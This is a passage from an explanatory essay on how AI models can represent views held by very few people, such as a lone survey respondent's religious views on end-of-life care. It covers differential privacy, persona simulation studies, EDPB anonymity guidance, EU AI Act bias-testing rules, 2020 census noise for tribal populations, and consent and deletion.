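Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five open models on book summaries, Reddit posts about mental health, and interviews about how people died. For the three models they discuss in detail, texts generated with differential privacy at an epsilon of 1 were 43% to 83% shorter than texts generated without it. (They report "at least 77%" shorter in their abstract, but they calculated that figure by dividing the longer length by the shorter one.) The variety of word pairs fell by about 10% to 29%,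 and the models made more grammatical errors.

They then trained classifiers on the synthetic text and tested them on two tasks.

| Task | Accuracy, no privacy | Accuracy, epsilon of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the cause of death | 87–88% | 84–87% |
| Recognizing a book's genre, out of 227 | 31–40% | 9–10% |

The training data had about 10,000 book summaries across 227 genres, or roughly 44 per genre, so many genres must have had only a few. We would expect the collapse if private text loses rare categories, but it isn't proof. The result is an average over all the genres, so it doesn't show which ones the text lost, and telling so many genres apart is difficult anyway.

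If Ruth is the only person who holds a view, and the guarantee covers everything she wrote with an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, a model that wouldn't have written about her view without her writing almost certainly still won't. Generating more text doesn't help, because the text can't contain more information about Ruth than the model does. Even a generator that expressed every view at its true frequency would leave hers out of a set of 50,000 comments 37% of the time.

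If more people hold the view, it may survive, depending on the training method. The remaining privacy risk depends on epsilon, the privacy unit, and whether the developer deletes the original comments.

When a public text, such as a pamphlet, already states the view, a developer can make that view common in the training data without using its holders' private records. A language model could write thousands of example conversations that apply the pamphlet's teaching, and another model could train on them. But if the first model misreads the pamphlet, it will repeat the mistake across thousands of conversations.

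### Asking the model to play a member

Telling the model to answer as a member of Ruth's denomination requires no data from anyone. But the model can draw only on what it learned about the denomination in training, and that may be mostly what outsiders have written about it.

Wang and colleagues compared four language models from 2023 with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some people answered questions as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. On questions about what life is like for the group, the models were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When asked for a visually impaired person's opinion on immigration, GPT-4's answer was about being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

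The researchers blame the training data. Online text seldom says who wrote it, and when a text names a group, its author may well be an outsider. This problem is likely to be severe for a small denomination, since journalists and former members may have written more about it than current members have. The models' portrayals of Black Americans were often closer to members' own answers when the prompt gave a typical name instead of a racial label. Using names won't help with a denomination whose members have ordinary names. The models did not misportray groups when judging whether a message was toxic, but the answers on those tasks barely differed between groups.

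The models also gave a narrower range of answers than people did on almost every measure. In 100 replies to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only three of five possible positions. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't fix this, even when the text stopped making sense. If 40% of Ruth's denomination disagreed with its doctrine, a model playing its members might never produce a dissenting answer.

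Newer models still struggle when they receive only demographics. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 US adults, using Claude Opus 5.5 in its current version. The table shows how often the simulations matched the real people's answers on the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family.

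| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| A two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's demographics improved the simulations by about one percentage point, while an interview improved them by ten. Combining the interview with survey answers also removed about half of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured in simulations based on demographics, including answers that varied too little.

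Researchers sometimes report such results as a share of how consistently people themselves answer. On that scale, the best of these simulations would score 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. The scale makes it easy to overlook how little a simulation has learned about the person.

Detailed data about a person doesn't always make predictions about them much more accurate. *Synthetic Personalities* describes a study in which accuracy across 164 outcomes was 0.748 with a full record of each person, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no information about the person. The study appears to be *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which concludes that full records add only slightly to accuracy. Park and colleagues' results may differ because their interviews covered people's lives and their views on social issues, which are close to the survey's subjects.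 The same interviews didn't improve predictions of how people would behave in games played for money.

An interview with Ruth could therefore produce a fairly good simulation of her. The model would need the transcript, about 6,500 words including her life story, every time it answered for her. This avoids training on her data, but it depends on one identifiable person even more than training on her forty answers would.

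### Which routes work for one holder?

The table separates a view with a single known holder from one that a group shares.

| Route | One holder | A group | Where the privacy risk moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers or a profile in the prompt | Yes, as that person's own view | Yes, if the examples come from several members | Prompts, logs and stored profiles |
| Retrieval of published texts | Only by quoting that person | Yes, even for a very small group | People in the texts, and users' searches |
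| Agreed statement | No | Yes, but it can hide dissent | Records of who took part and how they voted |
| Private synthetic text | No, unless the model has the view from elsewhere | Only if enough members are in the data | The original data, until the developer deletes it |
| Role play from a group label | No | Unreliable, especially for little-known groups | No new data, but a risk of misrepresentation |
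| Simulation from an interview | Yes, as that person | One member at a time | The interview transcript |

To get a consent form for herself, Ruth only needs to give the model two sentences about ventilators and one about feeding tubes. It doesn't matter whether anyone else agrees with her. The same three sentences could be misleading if the hospital wants a form for her whole denomination, because nothing in them shows that the first two are doctrine and the third is only her own view. The pamphlet or a second member could settle that, but Ruth's own data can't, however it is stored or processed.

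## What follows for consent, anonymity and data governance?

If a developer trains a model on Ruth's answers, her legal rights may extend to the model as well as to the survey. In the European Union, this depends mainly on whether the model is anonymous, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only information about identifiable people. Anonymity is hardest to achieve when a model has learned a view from very few people, and in those cases deleting one person's data could delete the view.

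### When is a trained model anonymous?

The main official guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the EU's data protection authorities. It says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A developer who claims anonymity has to show that it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or get such data by querying it, even by accident. Regulators consider every method that people are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and whatever else those people know. They may therefore demand more of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

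Both risks must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning every person in the training data. The EDPB applies a similar rule to datasets in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, a dataset that mixes anonymous and identifiable records counts as personal data unless its holder treats the two parts separately. An attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person.

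Suppose a neural network is trained on answers from 50,000 respondents, and a stranger could recover the answers of only one, Ruth. The whole model then contains personal data, because nobody can separate Ruth's parameters from everyone else's. Its legal status therefore depends on its most exposed respondent, who may well be someone unusual.

Some models fail the test by design. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. The same seems true of a model that predicts how a particular annotator would rate a message, given the annotator's ID, and of a reward model trained on Ruth alone, though the EDPB doesn't discuss either case.

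### A legal version of the memorization score

The draft guidelines set three criteria. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to another dataset, or infer something specific and meaningful about an individual. The survey would fail the first because nearly every respondent probably has a unique combination of forty answers. It might also fail the second. The EDPB suggests that answers to an opinion survey could pass if they come without traceable demographic details, but Ruth gave her age, region and denomination. The third criterion matters most for models because they usually don't contain separate records.

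The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference about someone depends on that person's data by drawing it twice, with and without the person's records. This is almost the same comparison as Feldman's label memorization score. If a model can predict Ruth's answer only when she was in the training data, the inference comes from her record, but if the prediction works equally well without her, it counts as knowledge about the population.

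Small groups fall in between. Suppose every member of a denomination gives the same answer to a yes/no question, and the developer publishes the total. The table shows how sure an outsider could be of one member's answer if they started with no idea how members would respond.

| Members | Without that member's answer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 91% | 100% |
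| 1,000 | 99.9% | 100% |

In a group of ten, each person's own answer adds only nine percentage points. The EDPB doesn't give a number for the minimum difference, but it suggests that the result should change someone's belief enough to affect what they do. It also describes a manager who learns that a whole team completed a survey and that nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5. The EDPB treats that total as information about each team member, so it would probably treat the denomination's unanimous total the same way.

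Like Feldman's score, the comparison can miss a model's dependence on a pair such as Ruth and her sister, so a careful tester would also remove all holders of the perspective at once.

Differential privacy limits the quantity this comparison measures. The EDPB's opinion lists it among the measures regulators should look for, though no single measure settles the question. But if Ruth is the only source for a view, a model can't represent that view and still pass the comparison.

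Failing one criterion doesn't automatically make a model personal data, because the EDPB then asks whether anyone could identify the person. A distant hospital may be unable to connect the model's prediction to Ruth, while a neighbour who knows her denomination can do it at once. The EDPB includes friends, colleagues and neighbours among the people a developer may have to consider, and warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. The same model could therefore be anonymous inside the hospital but not after a public release.

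### The case for regulating outputs

Stout (2026) argues in *LLMs Are Not Databases* against treating language models as stores of personal data. The paper comes from the International Center for Law and Economics, an advocacy institute. A database contains records that someone can look up, whereas a language model's parameters represent probabilities of words. Stout argues that models rarely copy training text, mostly copy passages that are very predictable or appear many times, and are unlikely to repeat something a private person wrote once.

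Stout concludes that the law should regulate what models disclose and how people use them, as US privacy law generally does. The US health privacy statute, for example, covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors. If Ruth's hospital used a chatbot that revealed her medical record, the hospital could be liable, but a company that had only trained a general model on web pages mentioning her illness would normally fall outside the statute.

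This approach has advantages for rare views. A model that learned from Ruth what her denomination believes, but never revealed anything about her, would be lawful. Stout is also right that an invented statement about Ruth doesn't prove that a model memorized her.

However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Stout counts only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying, but acknowledges that a model can disclose personal information in other words. The paper gives a copying rate of about 0.1%, based on a study in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues confirmed 604 copied passages among more than 600,000 outputs. But they checked only 1,800 of those outputs, so 604 is a minimum. Even an accurate average wouldn't show whether the model copied the words of people with rare views.

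Waiting for a harmful output also means Ruth has to find out about it. If an insurer used the model to guess her wishes, she might never learn where the guess came from. The paper surveys only US law, so it doesn't show that a developer could ignore the EDPB's test in Europe.

### Checking for bias takes sensitive data

Religious belief, like health, ethnic origin and political opinions, is in the special categories of data that the GDPR restricts most tightly. A developer normally needs explicit consent or another specific exemption to use it. The EDPB also cites a court ruling that a single sensitive item brings a whole dataset under the restriction if the developer collects the data together and can't separate the sensitive items at that stage. Leaving denomination out of the survey would reduce the risk to Ruth, but then the developer couldn't check whether the model works worse for her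 denomination than for others.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally let developers of "high-risk" AI systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, as well as the developers and users of other AI systems and models. A chatbot that drafts consent forms may not be high-risk, so its developer may not have been able to rely on the older provision.

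The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The main rules for high-risk systems now start later, in December 2027 and August 2028. In January, EU data protection bodies asked lawmakers to allow such uses of sensitive data only where strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported, and the final text keeps that condition.

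The developer must meet several other conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, can't do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the data have up-to-date security and privacy protection.
- Only authorized people have access, and no other party receives the data.
- The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
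- The developer records why it needed sensitive data.

Deletion is harder if the developer corrects the bias by training on the sensitive records. If the model memorizes Ruth's answers, deleting the file leaves information about her in the parameters. The regulation doesn't specify whether deleting the file would still meet the condition. Using her answers only to test the model avoids the problem, though once they are deleted the developer would need new data to test the next version.

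A small group also makes it harder to show that the data are necessary, because a test on so few people may reveal little. Suppose a model correctly predicts 90% of all respondents' answers but only 60% of holders' answers. If the developer tests it on one question with ten holders, it has a 17% chance of getting at least eight right, which is close enough to the overall 90% to look normal. If Ruth were the only holder tested, the developer couldn't distinguish bias against the group from one wrong guess.

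Article 4a permits this testing, but it doesn't oblige developers to check systems that aren't high-risk. It also covers only biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. A consent form that denies Ruth a choice because of her religion might qualify, but a model that merely predicts her denomination's opinions badly probably wouldn't.

### How census noise affected small populations

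The 2020 US census applied differential privacy to a whole country, including very small groups. The U.S. Census Bureau (2023) explains that an algorithm called SafeTab-P added small random numbers to population counts for detailed racial and ethnic groups, and for American Indian and Alaska Native tribes and villages. It did the same to tables of age and sex. The Bureau set targets for how large the resulting errors could be, and published more detail for larger groups.

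The same error matters much more for a small population. A count that is wrong by 20 people is off by 0.2% for a group of 10,000 but by 40% for a group of 50.

The loss of detail was also large. News4Jax's *Tribal nations face less accurate, more limited 2020 census data* (2023) cited a Federal Reserve paper's finding that about 80% of the tribal groups that used to receive full demographic data would no longer have ages reported by sex. In New Mexico, only the Navajo Nation would receive the most detailed tables, with almost two dozen age categories for each sex. Sixteen of the state's 22 populated tribal areas would probably get four, and two pueblos would get no age data.

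*2020 Census Data Products* (2020), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, describes early evidence of another problem. The economist Randall Akee compared the published 2010 counts with a test version that included privacy noise. In the test version, the American Indian and Alaska Native populations of nearly all the small reservations were too low, though often only slightly. Noise alone should raise about as many counts as it lowers, so the cause was probably a later step, in which the algorithm removed negative counts and made the tables add up.

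The National Congress of American Indians reviewed later test data in *2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System* (2021) because of concerns about the effects on tribal nations. According to PolicyMap's *How Will Differential Privacy Impact 2020 Census Data Quality?*, the Census Bureau took extra steps to reduce systematic undercounting in Native areas, so the shortfalls in the tests are not a measure of the errors in the final data.

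Critics were not satisfied. Liebler (2022), a sociologist at the University of Minnesota, said that in some places the population was "gone" from the figures, and that users had no official way to tell whether the figures for a particular place were wrong. A margin of error shows how large errors tend to be, but not which counts are badly off. Liebler's *Impacts of Differential Privacy on data about American Indian and Alaska Native people* lists what depends on these figures, including funding, lawsuits over water rights and the enforcement of anti-discrimination law.

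In *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a National Academies panel accepted that any method of protecting confidentiality makes data less accurate, and that how much less depends on officials' choices. It also noted that many small local governments have no other reliable source of data. Some of the census's errors came from undercounting rather than noise, so changing epsilon would not have fixed them. By the Bureau's estimate, the census missed 5.6% of American Indian and Alaska Native people living on reservations, which is 280 people in a population of 5,000.

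The dispute shows that protecting each member's privacy can harm the group's interests, though the comparison is imperfect because a tribe is not the same as a perspective and publishing counts is simpler than training a model. The dispute also shows the value of published accuracy targets, which gave tribes and researchers something specific to challenge. Developers of private models seldom publish anything comparable for small groups.

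### What one person's consent can't settle

Developers in Europe may not always need consent to train AI on personal data. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position for changes to data protection law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position would explicitly allow training without consent if developers have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effects on people, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Many developers already rely on this ground, although its legality is disputed. The proposal isn't law, and the European Parliament is expected to settle its position only in February 2027. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the current definition of personal data, so the question of anonymity would remain.

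Under the current GDPR, a legitimate interest isn't enough to justify using Ruth's survey answers, because they reveal her religion. Her explicit consent would cover her own record, but a model that learns from her what her denomination believes can also predict the answers of the other 19,999 members, who haven't consented.

The EDPB discusses a similar case, in which a bank uses anonymous records of old loans to predict that a new applicant won't repay. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but the old records are not, because the applicant was never in them. Similarly, if an insurer made a prediction about another member of Ruth's denomination, that member could have rights over the prediction, but she couldn't use them to stop the model from learning the pattern.

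Some groups therefore claim authority over data about them as a group. The best-known example is the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have a say in how others use it. Researchers and companies should be able to show how their work supports those peoples' self-determination, and should put their rights and wellbeing first throughout. Governments, funders and developers can adopt the principles, but they aren't legally binding.

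Tribes can also collect their own data. In *Federal Data and Tribal Data about Native People and Tribal Lands*, Liebler (2024) suggests that tribal enrolment records could become a useful source. Each tribe would then decide who sees the data and how much noise to add, if any. These records would not replace a census, because some people who live on tribal land aren't enrolled members.

Collective authority works best when a group has a legitimate body to exercise it. Tribes have governments, and a denomination may have clergy or an elected council, but people who distrust hospitals have no one to negotiate for them. Leaders can also disagree with members. If the council of Ruth's denomination refused to take part, letting it overrule Ruth would silence someone who wants hospitals to understand her, but if she could overrule the council, one member would define the view of 20,000. As a compromise,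 Ruth could decide what happens to her record, and the denomination could decide whether a developer may present the result as its view.

### When a holder asks for deletion

Under the GDPR, Ruth can withdraw her consent at any time, and the developer must then delete her record unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. The survey didn't ask for names, so the developer first has to work out which answers are hers. If she is the only respondent from her denomination, her denomination is enough to identify her record, which means the record was never anonymous.

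Her request doesn't necessarily apply to the model. If the model is anonymous, it contains no personal data about her, and the developer can keep using it. The EDPB takes this view even when the developer trained the model unlawfully. If the model isn't anonymous, using it may mean continuing to process her data, and the developer would need a legal ground for that.

If 1,000 people hold the view, the model may well be anonymous with respect to Ruth, and retraining without her data would hardly change it. If only Ruth holds the view, the model probably still depends on her data, and retraining without that data would remove the view unless another source supplies it. The right to deletion is therefore most likely to apply to the model when exercising that right would most damage the model's representation of the view.

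If Ruth is one of ten people who hold a view and she withdraws, retraining on the other nine should preserve the view but leave them more exposed. In the Gaussian problem discussed earlier, going from ten holders to nine raises the minimum an accurate model must memorize from about 1,000 bits to 1,100, and the average per person from 100 bits to about 123. If four more people left, the average would reach 400 bits. Each withdrawal therefore gives the remaining holders more reason to leave.

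Publishing a new version of a model after deleting someone's data can also expose that person. In an EDPB example, six engineers earn €550,000 in total and a second report shows that five of them earn €480,000 in total, so the sixth must earn €70,000. If a model stored the exact average of the ten holders' records, someone with the versions from before and after Ruth's deletion could recover her record by similar subtraction. Real models are far less transparent, and retraining once for several deletion requests would make such comparisons even harder.

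Retraining from scratch without her data is the surest way to remove her influence, but it is expensive for a large model. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove information from a finished model instead. Stout describes them as immature because they can damage the model or leave the information in place, and the experiment on rare area codes suggests that they work less well for unusual records. A developer can reduce the cost of retraining by using the survey only for fine-tuning, since a deletion request then requires repeating only that stage. Repeating it doesn't change copies that other people have already downloaded.

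If Ruth was the only source, the developer might want to delete her answers but keep one sentence summarizing her view. By the EDPB's comparison, that sentence would still come entirely from her. Other members of her denomination may want hospitals to know the view, but that isn't a good reason to override her request when the developer could use the clergy's pamphlet or recruit someone else. The developer could also ask her to write a short statement for publication, and accept a refusal.

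### What a data steward can decide and record

A data steward, the person responsible for how an organization uses a dataset, can't remove these conflicts but can make sure that someone deliberately decides how to handle them. The EDPB expects developers who claim anonymity to document their safeguards, the attacks they considered and the results of their tests. If regulators can't confirm the claim, they may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. For rare views, four more entries in this documentation would be useful.

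| Entry | What to record | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | People, not answers or texts, and the estimated number in the population | Whether to train on the view, recruit more holders or use a published source |
| Privacy unit | Whether the guarantee covers an answer, a text or a person, with its epsilon and delta | Whether the stated protection covers a holder's whole pattern of judgment |
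| Accuracy by group | Results for holders outside the training data, with margins of error | Whether the model has learned a shared view or only its sources |
| Exposure by group | Attack results for the most exposed person as well as the average | Whether to release the model, restrict access or retrain it |

The number of holders should come first, because it affects how much the steward can learn from the other entries. If Ruth is the only holder, the steward can't measure accuracy for the group and has little reason to train on her answers. It would be safer to use the pamphlet and look for more members. With ten holders, the steward might train with a guarantee for each person and hold out a few members for testing, although each one held out leaves fewer to train on. With 1,000, the steward can measure both accuracy and exposure reasonably well, and should check for smaller groups within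 the group that the average hides.

To count the people who hold a view, someone has to decide who holds it. For a denomination, a ticked box may be enough. For a view that appears only in people's answers, the steward would have to sort respondents by what they believe, which creates a new sensitive record about each of them.

The steward should also repeat the exposure tests from time to time. The EDPB notes that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks the developer tried, and it warns in draft guidelines that AI agents will probably make it easier to gather and combine information about people.

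The consent process could also use the count. When Ruth fills in the form, she can't know that nobody else from her denomination will. If respondents can leave a contact address, stored separately from their answers, the steward could write to those in very small groups before training, explain that they are among the few sources for a view, and ask whether they still want to take part.

The steward's records need protection too. If a public data sheet listed one respondent from Ruth's denomination, her parish would learn that somebody took part, and anyone who knew she had filled in the survey could connect the model's prediction to her. The steward can keep the exact number in the internal file and publish a range such as "fewer than 20".
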